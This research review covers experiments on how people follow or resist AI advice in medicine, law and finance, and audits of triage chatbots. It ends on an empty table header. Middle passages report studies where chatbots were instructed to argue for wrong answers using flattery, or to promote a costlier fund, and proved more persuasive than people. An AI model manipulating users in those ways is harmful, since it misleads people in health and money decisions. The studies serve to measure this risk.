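Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians and found that wrong AI suggestions barely affected their accuracy. This is limited evidence that physicians resist wrong advice, because their accuracy had little room to fall. They had a much harder task, naming a skin disease from a photograph without a list of options, and their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time without AI.

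A group of 320 medical students did the same task as the physicians. The students were more likely to be right only when the AI was right, which suggests that clinical experience helps. But the physicians' resistance to wrong advice also depended on forming their own opinion first. When they saw the AI's suggestion and its written explanation before answering, the share who never successfully overrode a wrong suggestion rose by 19 percentage points.

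Specialists can also give up correct answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries answered multiple-choice questions. They then saw an answer from CORA, a system that searches medical literature and links its answer to sources. CORA used Llama 4 Scout, a language model that anyone can download. The physicians judged whether each source supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own answers.

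Participants' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They adopted CORA's right answer in 64.3% of cases where they had been wrong, and kept their own right answer in 64.6% of cases where CORA was wrong. Their behaviour differed sharply depending on what they thought of the sources.

| Situation | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
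| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept their own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The second row covers only 48 decisions. The researchers also did not randomize which answers seemed well supported, so some physicians may have found a source convincing because they already doubted their own answer. Even so, these specialists had the relevant training and the source in front of them, and they abandoned a right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where CORA's wrong answer appeared to have support. Lay users who click on a chatbot's links are unlikely to do better.

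### Which errors people caught

People without medical training catch some errors. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, 15 short exchanges with a medical chatbot. Ten contained accurate advice and five wrong advice. Some replies sounded confident and others tentative, and seven included a disclaimer, such as a statement that the advice did not replace a medical opinion.

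On average, users trusted wrong advice about two points less than correct advice on a seven-point scale. But some errors were much easier to detect than others.

| Subject of the wrong advice | Intended tone | Said it was inaccurate | Said it was accurate | Willingness to follow it (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartburn | Confident | 76.5% | 11.3% | 2.44 |
| Child with high fever | Confident | 71.3% | 17.4% | 2.54 |
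| Rash | Confident | 58.3% | 21.7% | 2.87 |
| Chest pain | Tentative | 41.7% | 27.0% | 3.75 |
| Headache with disturbed vision | Tentative | 41.7% | 35.7% | 3.71 |

Participants in Denecke and Gabarron's experiment caught the heartburn error most often and the chest-pain and headache errors least often. They also did well on the child's fever. These results only partly support Denecke and Gabarron's suggestion that people detect false reassurance more easily for conditions they know to be dangerous, such as chest pain, than for heartburn or rashes.

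The wording may explain more. The wrong heartburn advice was to ignore the problem because "Heartburn is never dangerous", and many people know that "never" is too strong. The headache advice was to rest and drink water because the cause was "probably" eye strain or dehydration, which is what a sensible friend might say. Most people caught the three errors that were worded confidently and missed the two that were worded tentatively. Five examples are too few to separate the effect of tone from that of subject, but they are a reason to doubt that hedged language always protects users.

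For accurate advice, the intended tone made almost no difference. On a seven-point scale for how confident the chatbot sounded, replies meant to be confident averaged 5.39 and tentative ones 5.33. Willingness to follow the advice averaged 5.10 for the confident replies and 5.16 for the tentative ones. Disclaimers had no consistent effect either. The share of people who said they would seek a second opinion ranged from about 50% to 90% across replies with a disclaimer and from about 40% to 90% across replies without one.

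The study was a survey rather than a controlled experiment. Everyone read the same replies, which differed in several ways at once, and no clinician checked which were accurate. Participants had to rate the accuracy of every reply, which probably made them more suspicious than someone who wants help with a headache. That may be one reason they noticed more errors than the participants in Shekar's study. The errors may also have been more obvious because an AI tool wrote them on request.

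### People can also trust AI too little

*Taking Advice from ChatGPT* (Zhang, 2023) reports that hesitating to use AI advice was a more harmful mistake than relying on it too much. In the experiment, 118 students at the University of California, Berkeley, answered a total of 2,828 multiple-choice questions on 25 school and college subjects. For each question, they divided 100% of their confidence among four options, saw an answer from GPT-3.5, adjusted their confidence, and then learned the correct answer. Whether they thought the advice came from an AI chatbot or an expert made no significant difference to how much they used it.

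Zhang calculated the weight on advice as Logg and colleagues did, treating GPT-3.5's answer as advice to be 100% confident in the option it recommended. The average weight was 36.7%, but a weight of 61% would have produced the best scores. A student who first gave the recommended option a 20% chance would raise it to 49% at the average weight and to 69% at the best one. When students gave GPT-3.5's answer less than a 10% chance of being right, it was right 42% of the time.

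The students also misjudged where the model was strong, trusting it too much on elementary mathematics and too little on ten other subjects. They tended to accept advice completely or ignore it, and would have done better by giving the model's advice their own average weight of 36.7% on every question. However, Berkeley business students taking an academic quiz are an unusual group, and they knew more about many of the questions than a patient knows about a diagnosis.

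People also undertrusted AI in the medical experiments. Xu's lay participants were 75.8% accurate with AI help, but would have reached 83.3% by accepting every AI verdict. The physicians who used CORA rejected its correct answer in 61 of the 171 cases where their own answer was wrong. The same person can trust AI too much on one question and too little on the next, so advising people to trust AI less, or more, would correct some of their mistakes and add others.

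### Remedies that researchers have tested

A useful remedy has to reduce people's reliance on wrong answers more than their reliance on right ones. General warnings do not seem to do this. Disclaimers have shown weak results, and *Awareness, attitudes, and utilization of large language models among healthcare students* describes a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues in which warning medical students that AI can be wrong did not meaningfully change their diagnoses. Those students already gave little weight to advice labelled as ChatGPT's, so warnings might affect more trusting users differently.

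*Is That Clear?* (2026) summarises an experiment in which people relied less on an AI's answers when it expressed doubt in the first person, as in "I'm not sure, but". The experiment used medical questions and included incorrect answers, according to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026). Explicit admissions of doubt may work better than the tentative phrasing in Denecke and Gabarron's survey, which participants still heard as confident. Such admissions help users choose between answers only if the AI expresses more doubt when it is more likely to be wrong. If every answer carries the same caveat, people will either ignore it or distrust the good answers as well.

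**Showing sources and reasons.** *Is That Clear?* summarises another experiment, in which sources helped people reject incorrect answers but explanations increased their reliance on AI. Both made people less willing to ask follow-up questions. The CORA study shows that sources can also mislead people when they only appear to support the answer. Explanations can help too, since the students in Zhang's quiz could recognise right advice only when it came with written reasons. They may help less with a photograph of a mole, which, unlike many quiz questions, seldom contains everything needed to follow the reasoning.

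*The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe) reports that the researchers who ran the mole experiment suggest users commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. Their evidence that this helps lay users is modest. Showing the AI's verdict first increased the share of people who never overcame its errors by an average of 8.4 percentage points, but the increase was not significant, and final accuracy was the same in either order. Other studies have found that prompts to think about an answer reduce overreliance or help people spot flawed claims. People tend to like such prompts less, so a company competing for users has little reason to add them.

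Xu and colleagues propose that a system should call for a human opinion whenever its suggestion greatly changes a user's first assessment, but they did not test this. It would direct attention to the cases where the AI most influences the user's judgment, but it would not help people who use a chatbot because they cannot reach a professional.

### What makes an error easier to catch

Prior knowledge most clearly helps people notice wrong advice. In the mole experiment, people who were never right when the AI was wrong had been 65.8% accurate without it, compared with 72.5% for everyone else. The people with the most to gain from AI advice were therefore also the easiest to mislead. Feeling knowledgeable may not be enough, since Denecke and Gabarron found no significant link between people's confidence in understanding health information and their trust in the chatbot.

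Attitudes to AI may also matter. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) asked 295 people to tell real faces from AI-generated ones, using guidance that was right only half the time. Among those who thought the guidance came from AI, people with more positive attitudes to AI did worse. Trust in humans was not linked to worse performance among those who thought the guidance came from people.

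Perceived risk makes people more cautious, but not necessarily better at judging whether advice is accurate. Participants in the Denecke and Gabarron survey rated a confident and accurate reply about a child's fever 5.84 out of 7 for how confident it sounded, but 4.95 for their willingness to follow it. 30% said another accurate reply about fever was wrong. Parents who hesitate over a chatbot's advice may avoid a dangerous error, or they may delay doing the right thing. A risk that users do not recognise cannot make them cautious, which is a particular problem when the wrong advice is that nothing serious is happening.

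*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on checking answers. Participants answered difficult questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. The researchers instructed the assistant to argue for a particular answer, which in the first four conversations was right every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. They used the fifth conversation to measure how much that record had affected people's trust.

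When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the assistant that had always been right 67% of the time and the one that had always been wrong 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the first 38% of the time and the second 48%, so even long conversations with an assistant that was always wrong had not taught them to doubt it.

People seem more likely to accept wrong advice when they discuss it with the AI. Jones and colleagues found that live discussions persuaded people much more than simply seeing the AI's answer, and that flattery was the tactic most closely linked to persuasion. Experiments that show people a single written reply may therefore understate how persuasive a wrong chatbot can be. However, the assistant in this study deliberately argued for wrong answers, which ordinary chatbots are not designed to do.

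Being able to check an answer also helps only the users who do so. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites research in which people who had AI help with medical questions checked facts less often and performed worse. Users have no quick way to check a credence good such as pension advice. If the advice is wrong, later answers from the same chatbot will seem as trustworthy as the first until the error surfaces.

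## Experiments in which people use AI to reach a decision

In most of the experiments with wrong advice, the researchers wrote the question, obtained the AI's answer and showed it to the participants. Someone who consults a chatbot at home also has to describe the problem in their own words, answer any questions it asks, work out which part of the reply matters and then choose. A decision experiment can include all of these steps. The researchers give participants a problem for which they have already determined the best solution, and the participants work through it with an AI and give their own final answer.

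### Ten medical cases and three chatbots

Bean and colleagues published the central experiment in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Three doctors wrote ten cases about common conditions. In one, a young man develops a severe headache after a night out with friends. In another, a new mother is constantly breathless and exhausted. The doctors revised each case until they agreed on the right disposition, or course of action. The five options were self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department and an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each case. Every case contained unnecessary details, so participants had to decide what to mention.

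Between August and October 2024, 1,298 UK adults worked through up to two cases each, imagining that the symptoms were their own. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the web before answering), or whatever they would normally use at home (the control group). Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, most often the National Health Service's. Participants then chose a disposition and named the conditions that led them to it. Each group produced 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full cases directly to the models.

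| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer included one | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right disposition | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right disposition | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

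The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). For example, if a third of the chatbot users' answers named a relevant condition, about 47% of the control group's answers would. The control group was also 1.57 times more likely to name one of the serious conditions that the doctors had marked as red flags.

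Choosing the right care matters more to a patient's safety than naming the illness, and the chatbots made no detectable difference to that choice. Participants chose the right level of care 43% of the time overall, compared with 20% for guessing, and no chatbot group differed significantly from the control group. All four groups tended to choose less urgent care than was needed. The much-quoted fall in accuracy, from an average of 94.9% for the models alone to under 34.5% for people using them, is for recognising the illness. The models alone chose the right level of care only 56.3% of the time on average, so accuracy had less room to fall when people used them.

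### Where the right answer got lost

The models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when tested alone, but in only about 69% of their conversations with participants, a drop of 26 percentage points. Participants then reported one in under 34.5% of their answers, a further and larger drop of at least 34 points.

Incomplete descriptions from users account for part of the first loss. More than half of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read opened with one. The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, the model focused on a single term that was not central to the case ("pre-eclampsia" in one, "Saudi Arabia" in the other). In two more, it first made a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones when the user gave more details. One model recommended an incomplete US phone number and then the Australian emergency line, although the participants lived in Britain.

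Small differences in wording also changed the advice, as with the two users who described a brain bleed in similar terms and received opposite instructions. The New York Times' *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) reproduces the message that led GPT-4o to recommend emergency care, in which the user said that the headache had come on "suddenly" and was the worst ever.

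The second, larger loss is visible in counts from the whole experiment. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did only slightly better than if they had chosen at random from the chatbot's suggestions. Some had narrowed the conversation with closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause. One participant defended a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Others handled the chatbot well. One appeared to hold back some symptoms to test its suggestions against them later, and a few steered it away from a mistake.

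In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) came close to testing whether giving the AI the complete case solves the problems caused by incomplete descriptions. In March 2024, they showed each of 600 adults in Germany one of 27 cases, which real patients had written while deciding whether to seek care. Participants chose between emergency care, a doctor and self-care. Half then read ChatGPT's reply to the full text of the case, and the other half read the result from Ada, a symptom-checker app into which the researchers had entered the symptoms. All participants then chose again.

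Ada's advice raised accuracy from 53.2% to 64.5%. ChatGPT's advice left it almost unchanged (54.8% before and 54.2% after), even though no information had been left out. The advice itself may have been the problem, because *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* found that the ChatGPT models of that period almost never recognised a case suited to self-care. In separate interviews with 24 people who used the tools themselves, some complained of generic replies and too much information to take in.

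The German trial shows that a well-designed tool can improve lay people's choices. It is less clear that they would do as well if they had to enter their own symptoms into Ada.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

Developers usually test medical AI with methods that cost less than recruiting hundreds of people. Bean and colleagues checked whether two of those methods would have predicted their result.

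The researchers first gave the models 236 questions from medical licensing exams on the conditions in the ten cases. The models mostly reached the 60% pass mark. But in several cases, a model scored more than 80% on the relevant exam questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it gave the right answer.

The second method replaced the participants with a language model. GPT-4o read each case, played the patient, consulted one of the three chatbots and answered the same two questions. Over 300 conversations, these simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right disposition 57.3% of the time, better than people on both. They were also far more uniform than people, choosing the right disposition in all ten runs or in none for 26 of the 30 combinations of chatbot and case. How often they named a relevant condition in a given case had no relationship to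 how often real people did.

A simulated patient is given the whole case and probably leaves out different details than a real person would, if it leaves out any. This is a reason to be cautious about later studies that test newer models on simulated users.

### How far the medical result reaches

Bean and colleagues regard their result for these 2024 models as a lower bound because newer models will probably score higher on medical tests, but they doubt that higher scores will automatically help users. The table supports this doubt for naming conditions. GPT-4o alone already named a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases, so better medical knowledge could add at most about five points. Any further improvement in users' results would have to come from the model asking better questions and making its main conclusion harder to miss. Better knowledge could still help with dispositions, which GPT-4o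 got wrong about a third of the time.

The cases were also invented, and participants earned £2.25 regardless of their answers. A person with a real headache knows when it started, can answer questions that the written case does not cover, and has a strong reason to get the decision right. But pain and fear could also make that person describe the symptoms less clearly. The cases covered common conditions with familiar symptoms, which a search engine is likely to handle well. The chatbots might have compared better with search engines on rare conditions.

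Members of the control group could search the web and use the NHS website. This is the right comparison for many users, who have the same websites at home, though some critics might call the control group too strong. The experiment does not show that a chatbot is useless to people who would otherwise rely on a guess or a rumour.

In the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, Rebecca Payne, a GP and one of the researchers, says that AI "just isn't ready to take on the role of the physician". The models' errors give her grounds for that view, but no participant in the experiment consulted a doctor. The experiment compared chatbots with the ways people ordinarily manage without a doctor, so it did not measure how much better they would have chosen after seeing one.

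The scoring may also exaggerate the gap between models and people. An answer counted as right if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, so a model that names many possibilities has more chances to match than a person who names one. This does not affect the comparison between chatbot users and the control group, because both groups answered the same question under the same rule.

### What lay people leave out

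Doctors can often make a diagnosis from the history they draw out with questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients. For 66 of them, the doctor's diagnosis based on the referral letter and the patient's history matched the one finally accepted. Patients who consult a chatbot have to supply much of that history unprompted.

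Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LexPilot*, measured the same difficulty in law in a small Chinese experiment with eight law students and eight undergraduates with no legal training. Each student spent two minutes reading the claims and facts of a real civil case. The student then wrote to a legal assistant from memory, describing the case from the plaintiff's side and asking whether the claims would succeed. Legal experts had marked the details that each dispute depended on. The law students included 86.6% of those details and the lay students 68.1%.

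The messages were about the same length, so the lay students had filled much of theirs with less important facts. But the groups were tiny, and the task also tested memory. Law students may remember legally important facts more easily because they understand them, while a real plaintiff has lived through the dispute and has the documents at hand.

Chatbots could make up for this by telling the user what is missing, but they seldom did so in the same study. Zhang and colleagues gave three advanced models consultations that lacked essential facts. The models explicitly pointed out the gap in only 4.2% to 7.3% of replies, and in 34.4% to 41.3% they simply predicted how the court would rule.

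The researchers then tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 432 real judgments. They wrote a complete and an incomplete consultation for each and instructed the models to ask for any crucial facts they lacked. Claude Opus 5 was best at telling the two kinds apart, with a score of 0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect. In a separate test, the models were required to ask a question. Within two rounds, Claude Opus 5 asked at least one relevant and answerable question in 74% of the incomplete consultations. Asking questions improved the models' predictions of the verdicts, but they were still about 24% worse on average than when the models had all the facts from the start. A language model played the client throughout, so results with real clients could be quite different.

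### Why models answer before they ask

Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, attribute the problem to training. A language model first learns to continue text, then to give replies that people like. In their view, neither stage teaches it that an unmentioned symptom may be the most important one, or that missing a rare emergency is far worse than ordering an unnecessary scan. A clinician who hears only that a patient has had a headache since yesterday considers more possibilities and asks how fast it came on.

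Sivanathan and colleagues cite a test with 1,000 simulated headache consultations. When the researchers reduced the patient's account from complete to 20% complete, the share of consultations in which the models recognised that they could not yet decide rose only from 5.2% to 13.8%. The models did not consider a wider range of diagnoses either. Sivanathan and colleagues also attribute the results of Bean's experiment more to the models not asking questions, and to the right condition being lost before the final answer, than to patients describing their symptoms poorly. That reading fits the larger loss at the second stage, though people also contributed by leaving out the right condition when it was on the screen.

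Hua and colleagues use the term "preformulation gap" for the distance between a patient's first vague or misleading complaint and a description that a clinician could use. In their example, a patient writes that they are throwing up and may have food poisoning. When the researchers sent such a message to ChatGPT in July 2026, GPT-5.5 Instant listed the symptoms of food poisoning, recommended small sips of fluid and bland food, described the warning signs that call for urgent care, and only then asked four questions, including one about major medical conditions. A patient who reads that far might reply that they have diabetes, have skipped an insulin injection and are breathing strangely, which suggests diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication. A patient too ill to finish a long message might stop at the advice about food and never see the question.

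The researchers tested this on three models: OpenAI's chat-latest, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They wrote four scripted patients whose harmless-sounding first messages hid a possible danger, and ran each script once with each model. In 9 of the 12 first replies, the model gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any question. The patient with a sore calf got advice for a pulled muscle before any question about blood clots, although later messages revealed swelling after a long journey and the use of hormonal contraception. The models were more careful when the complaint sounded alarming. When a patient's first message mentioned chest pain, all three began with emergency warning signs and questions.

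Hua and colleagues acknowledge that giving advice before asking questions is not always unsafe. When a patient stated a plan to do something risky, the models corrected it in eight cases out of nine. The study used only four scripts, written to expose the problem, so it cannot show how often the problem occurs, but it does show that the problem persisted in models in use in mid-2026.

### Chatbots that ask questions first

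Hua and colleagues found that a short instruction fixed part of the problem. They repeated the test after telling the models to ask the questions most likely to change the urgency, correct unsafe plans, recommend a level of care and write a summary for a clinician. None of the 12 first replies then gave self-care advice too early, and 10 of the 12 conversations contained a summary. But the models still did not reliably ask the right questions. Only one of the three asked the vomiting patient about chronic illness or medication in its first reply, compared with none without the instruction.

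Users also have to notice a chatbot's questions. Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, watched people discuss their own health problems with experimental chatbots that Google had designed to ask for more information. In the first round, one version asked questions for several turns before answering. All ten participants answered its questions, and eight preferred it to a version that answered immediately. In the second round, the chatbot gave longer replies with its questions in the middle or at the end, and only one participant in ten answered them directly. One took them for "rhetorical questions". OpenAI's claim that its newer models ask more follow-up questions is therefore weak evidence of safety unless users notice and answer those questions.

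Google's researchers had 130 US adults compare an ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash with a two-column AI assistant that showed its questions in one column and its answer so far in the other. The two-column assistant asked specific questions in 88% of its first replies, compared with 8% for Gemini, and participants found it more helpful and better suited to their situation. They had no clear preference about which to use in future. The study measured perceived helpfulness, and the researchers had told participants not to act on what they learned.

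*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a much larger Google experiment, measured accuracy. It randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Participants described their own symptoms, so the objection about invented cases does not apply. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four drew out more information, either with the standard questions that medical students learn or with questions the model chose.

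Each of the four was significantly more accurate than the user-led version, by an average of 27.6%. An answer counted as accurate if one of its five suggested diagnoses matched a clinician's diagnosis, whether the participant received it before or after the study conversation. The versions with standard questions reached 77.5% accuracy and those that chose their own questions reached 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. For 517 participants, the chatbot was also more accurate than doctors who proposed diagnoses from the same conversations without seeing its suggestions. The doctors had only the transcripts and could not ask their own questions or examine the participants.

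This is good evidence that asking questions first makes up for much of the loss from incomplete descriptions. The evidence comes from the 1,228 participants who reported a clinician's diagnosis, fewer than one in ten of the total, although they resembled the others in age and gender. Breda and colleagues scored the list of five diagnoses but did not measure whether users could pick out the right one or chose the right level of care, the stage at which Bean's participants lost the most.

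Other promising trials have excluded the patients for whom the choice matters most. Sivanathan and colleagues describe a study in which AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients, spoke to 100 people before their urgent-care appointments. Clinic staff had already screened out anyone who needed emergency care, and a physician watched every conversation. These precautions were sensible in an early trial, but because of them the study could not show what AMIE does when a frightened patient has an unrecognised emergency and no one is watching.

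None of these studies of newer models fully repeats Bean's comparison between lay people who chose a course of action after a conversation with a chatbot and a control group who chose without one. The studies do make it plausible that a chatbot designed to ask questions first would do better than GPT-4o did in 2024. But better questions may not be enough, because in the German trial people's choices did not improve even though ChatGPT had the complete case.

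### How much of the advice reaches a pension

Unlike medical cases that have a right answer, the choice of a pension portfolio depends partly on how much risk the saver is willing to bear. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, therefore measured how much advice changed people's choices. In spring 2024, they studied 400 South Korean employees aged 35 to 55 who bore the investment risk in their own workplace pensions. Participants divided an imaginary pension balance among eleven investment products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Each then saw one of two AI recommendations and could revise the portfolio.

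From the same product information, GPT-4 Turbo had recommended an aggressive portfolio concentrated in riskier products, and GPT-4o a more cautious and varied one. The researchers scored each final portfolio on a scale where the cautious recommendation was 0 and the aggressive one was 1. The two groups' average scores differed by 0.37, so about 37% of the difference between the recommendations carried over into people's portfolios. For example, if one recommendation had put 20% of the money in high-risk products and the other 60%, the groups' final portfolios would have differed by about 15 percentage points.

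Most people partly followed the advice. Of the 400 participants, 81% changed their portfolios, and 95% of those moved towards the recommendation, typically by about half the distance. A short written rationale made no detectable difference. People who wrongly believed that their own portfolio was better than the AI's in every respect changed it as much as others did, but moved less towards the recommendation.

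Assignment to the aggressive recommendation raised both expected return and volatility but did not detectably change the Sharpe ratio, which measures return above a safe rate per unit of risk. A saver's exposure to a market crash could therefore depend on which model they asked. The study had no group without advice, so it does not show whether either recommendation left people better off. It also used a fixed recommendation, and savers who can discuss the advice with a chatbot may follow it more or less closely.

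These results qualify the simulation by Choukhmane and colleagues, in which people followed GPT-5.2's advice for life. If real savers follow the advice only halfway, they will probably get a smaller share of both its benefits and its mistakes.

### When the chatbot promotes the wrong fund

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, gave participants a choice with a right answer. Their team at the University of Bayreuth ran the experiment online in April and May 2026. Participants decided how much of a regular income to invest in each of six periods, then chose between two funds that tracked the same index but charged different fees. Fund A took 2 units from every payment and 9% of the final value. Fund B took 6 units from every payment and 3% of the final value.

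The index affects both funds equally, so the better one is whichever leaves more after fees:

- Fund A: (*x* − 2) × 0.91
- Fund B: (*x* − 6) × 0.97

Someone who invests 50 units at a time keeps the equivalent of 43.68 in Fund A and 42.68 in Fund B. Someone who invests 90 keeps 80.08 in Fund A and 81.48 in Fund B. However the market moves, Fund A pays more on investments below about 66.7 units, and Fund B pays more above that.

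One group of participants chose a fund alone, and a second first exchanged up to ten messages with a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini. The second group did not know that the researchers had instructed the chatbot to promote one of the funds, picked at random. A third group used the same chatbot but learned that it belonged to their bank, and that a participant playing the bank would earn a bonus depending on which fund the investors chose. A fourth group consulted another participant, who had to promote one of the funds and earned £2.50 if the investor chose it.

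| Source of advice | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, neutral presentation | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Another participant | 80.1% | 48.8% |

Without advice, 63.7% of participants chose the better fund. The neutral chatbot raised that share by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. If it had promoted the better fund in a share *p* of cases, the average change would have been 23.6 × *p* − 29.3 × (1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* is above about 55%. A lay adviser moved people less in both directions, so one who was equally likely to be right or wrong would have left the share choosing the better fund about the same.

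The warning about the bank's interest did not significantly weaken the chatbot's influence. Participants knew that the bank stood to gain but not from which fund, so they could not tell which way to correct for the bias. Greubel and colleagues also ran a smaller test with 200 people who said they worked as financial advisers. These advisers were more persuasive than the lay advisers but less persuasive than the chatbot. They had to advise a stranger in a chat window, without the relationship that an adviser builds with a client over several meetings.

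GPT-5 mini gave bad advice because of the instruction, not for lack of ability. When the researchers removed the instruction and asked it to identify the better fund for 1,000 randomly chosen amounts, it was right 99% of the time. An ordinary user asking this question would probably have received good advice and followed it. The danger in this experiment comes from whoever writes the chatbot's instructions, and it is greatest when that is a bank or broker that earns more from the worse product. The chatbot was also given the amount and both funds' fees from the start, so investors could not leave out crucial facts the way patients did.

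The researchers suggest that the chatbot argued better. Their evidence is that its side of the conversation scored higher for persuasiveness. But GPT-5 mini gave those scores too, and it may give higher scores to arguments like its own.

The stakes were small in both experiments, and participants earned an average of only £4.46 at Bayreuth, so people might weigh the advice differently if their own savings were at risk. A 2026 field experiment by Yang and colleagues comes closer to that situation. According to Choi and colleagues, customers of a savings bank received advice from a purpose-built AI system before making a series of investment decisions. Greubel and colleagues report that adding a human adviser could make the customers more willing to follow the AI's advice. A bank that wants customers to trust its AI may therefore have a reason to keep some of its advisers, but they protect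 customers only if they correct the AI when it is wrong.

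## Audits of the advice itself

The Bayreuth researchers ran a small audit when they asked GPT-5 mini directly which fund was better. In an audit, researchers ask a chatbot a fixed set of questions and grade its replies against a standard, such as the agreed view of several doctors or an economic theory. Audits don't measure whether users understand the advice or act on it.

Audits cost little to run at scale, and researchers can change one detail of a question while keeping everything else the same. But audits can't show what lay users would do with the answers. In Bean's study, participants using the models identified far fewer conditions than the models did alone. The results also depend on how researchers word the questions, what form of answer they require and who decides what is correct. Researchers have disputed all three in a widely reported audit of ChatGPT Health.

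### ChatGPT Health and medical emergencies

Less than seven weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, Ramaswamy and colleagues published a test of its advice on how urgently to seek care. They wrote two versions of each of 30 medical scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and the other with added findings such as blood tests and vital signs. They ran each of the 60 versions under 16 conditions, for a total of 960 replies. The conditions varied the patient's race and sex, whether family or friends played the symptoms down, and whether the patient faced a barrier to care such as a lack of insurance.

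ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of care for each vignette. Three physicians had already decided which levels were correct, and half of the vignettes had a single correct level.

| Correct level of care | Vignettes | Correct replies |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 76.9% |
| Go to an emergency department now | 4 | 48.4% |

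ChatGPT Health under-triaged, meaning it advised less urgent care than the case needed, in 33 of 64 replies about emergencies. This 52% rate made the study well known. The 64 replies came from only four vignettes covering two diagnoses, asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. ChatGPT Health never under-triaged in a separate set of 128 replies about stroke, meningitis, a severe allergic reaction and a tear in the aorta. Pooling the two sets would lower the rate to 17%, so the headline figure depends heavily on which emergencies the researchers chose.

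ChatGPT Health's asthma replies described a slightly raised carbon dioxide level as "an early sign you're not ventilating well", but wrongly advised seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours on the grounds that the patient could still speak in full sentences.

Reassurance from family or friends also affected the advice, though less than the published odds ratio of 11.7 suggests. The effect was significant only in borderline cases, where the physicians accepted either of two neighbouring levels of urgency. In those cases, 13.3% of replies moved to a different level with reassurance, compared with 3.3% without it. Of the 40 replies that moved, with or without reassurance, 21 moved to a less urgent level. Of the 32 that moved with reassurance, 30 stayed within the range the physicians accepted.

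A less publicised and perhaps more worrying result concerns a banner ChatGPT Health can show that links to a suicide and crisis helpline. In one vignette, a 27-year-old described suicidal thoughts and had a method in mind. The banner appeared in all 16 replies when the vignette included no test results, but in none of the 16 when it included normal results, which have no bearing on the danger. Across a wider set of 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared for only four, and more reliably for a person who had no method in mind than for people who did.

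### How the answer format changed the result

The prompts in that test required ChatGPT Health to answer with a single letter from A to D, use only the information in the message, and ask no questions. People at home don't use a chatbot that way. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies of how much these rules mattered.

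The first used 17 new scenarios and five models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models chose the right level of care 63.6% of the time under the exam-style rules and 70.1% of the time when they received ordinary patient messages and could answer freely. The researchers also gave each model one asthma case 25 times in each answer format. In free text, all five models recommended emergency care every time. When they had to answer with a letter, the two Claude models chose emergency care every time. GPT-5.2 chose it 4 times out of 25, Gemini 3 Flash 6 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never.

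The second study used Ramaswamy's 60 vignettes but tested GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 instead of GPT-5.2. The researchers rewrote each vignette in a patient's style without changing the facts, and a physician checked the rewrites. Two language models converted the free-text replies into one of the four levels. This time, natural wording slightly lowered accuracy when the models answered in free text.

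| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Right level, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
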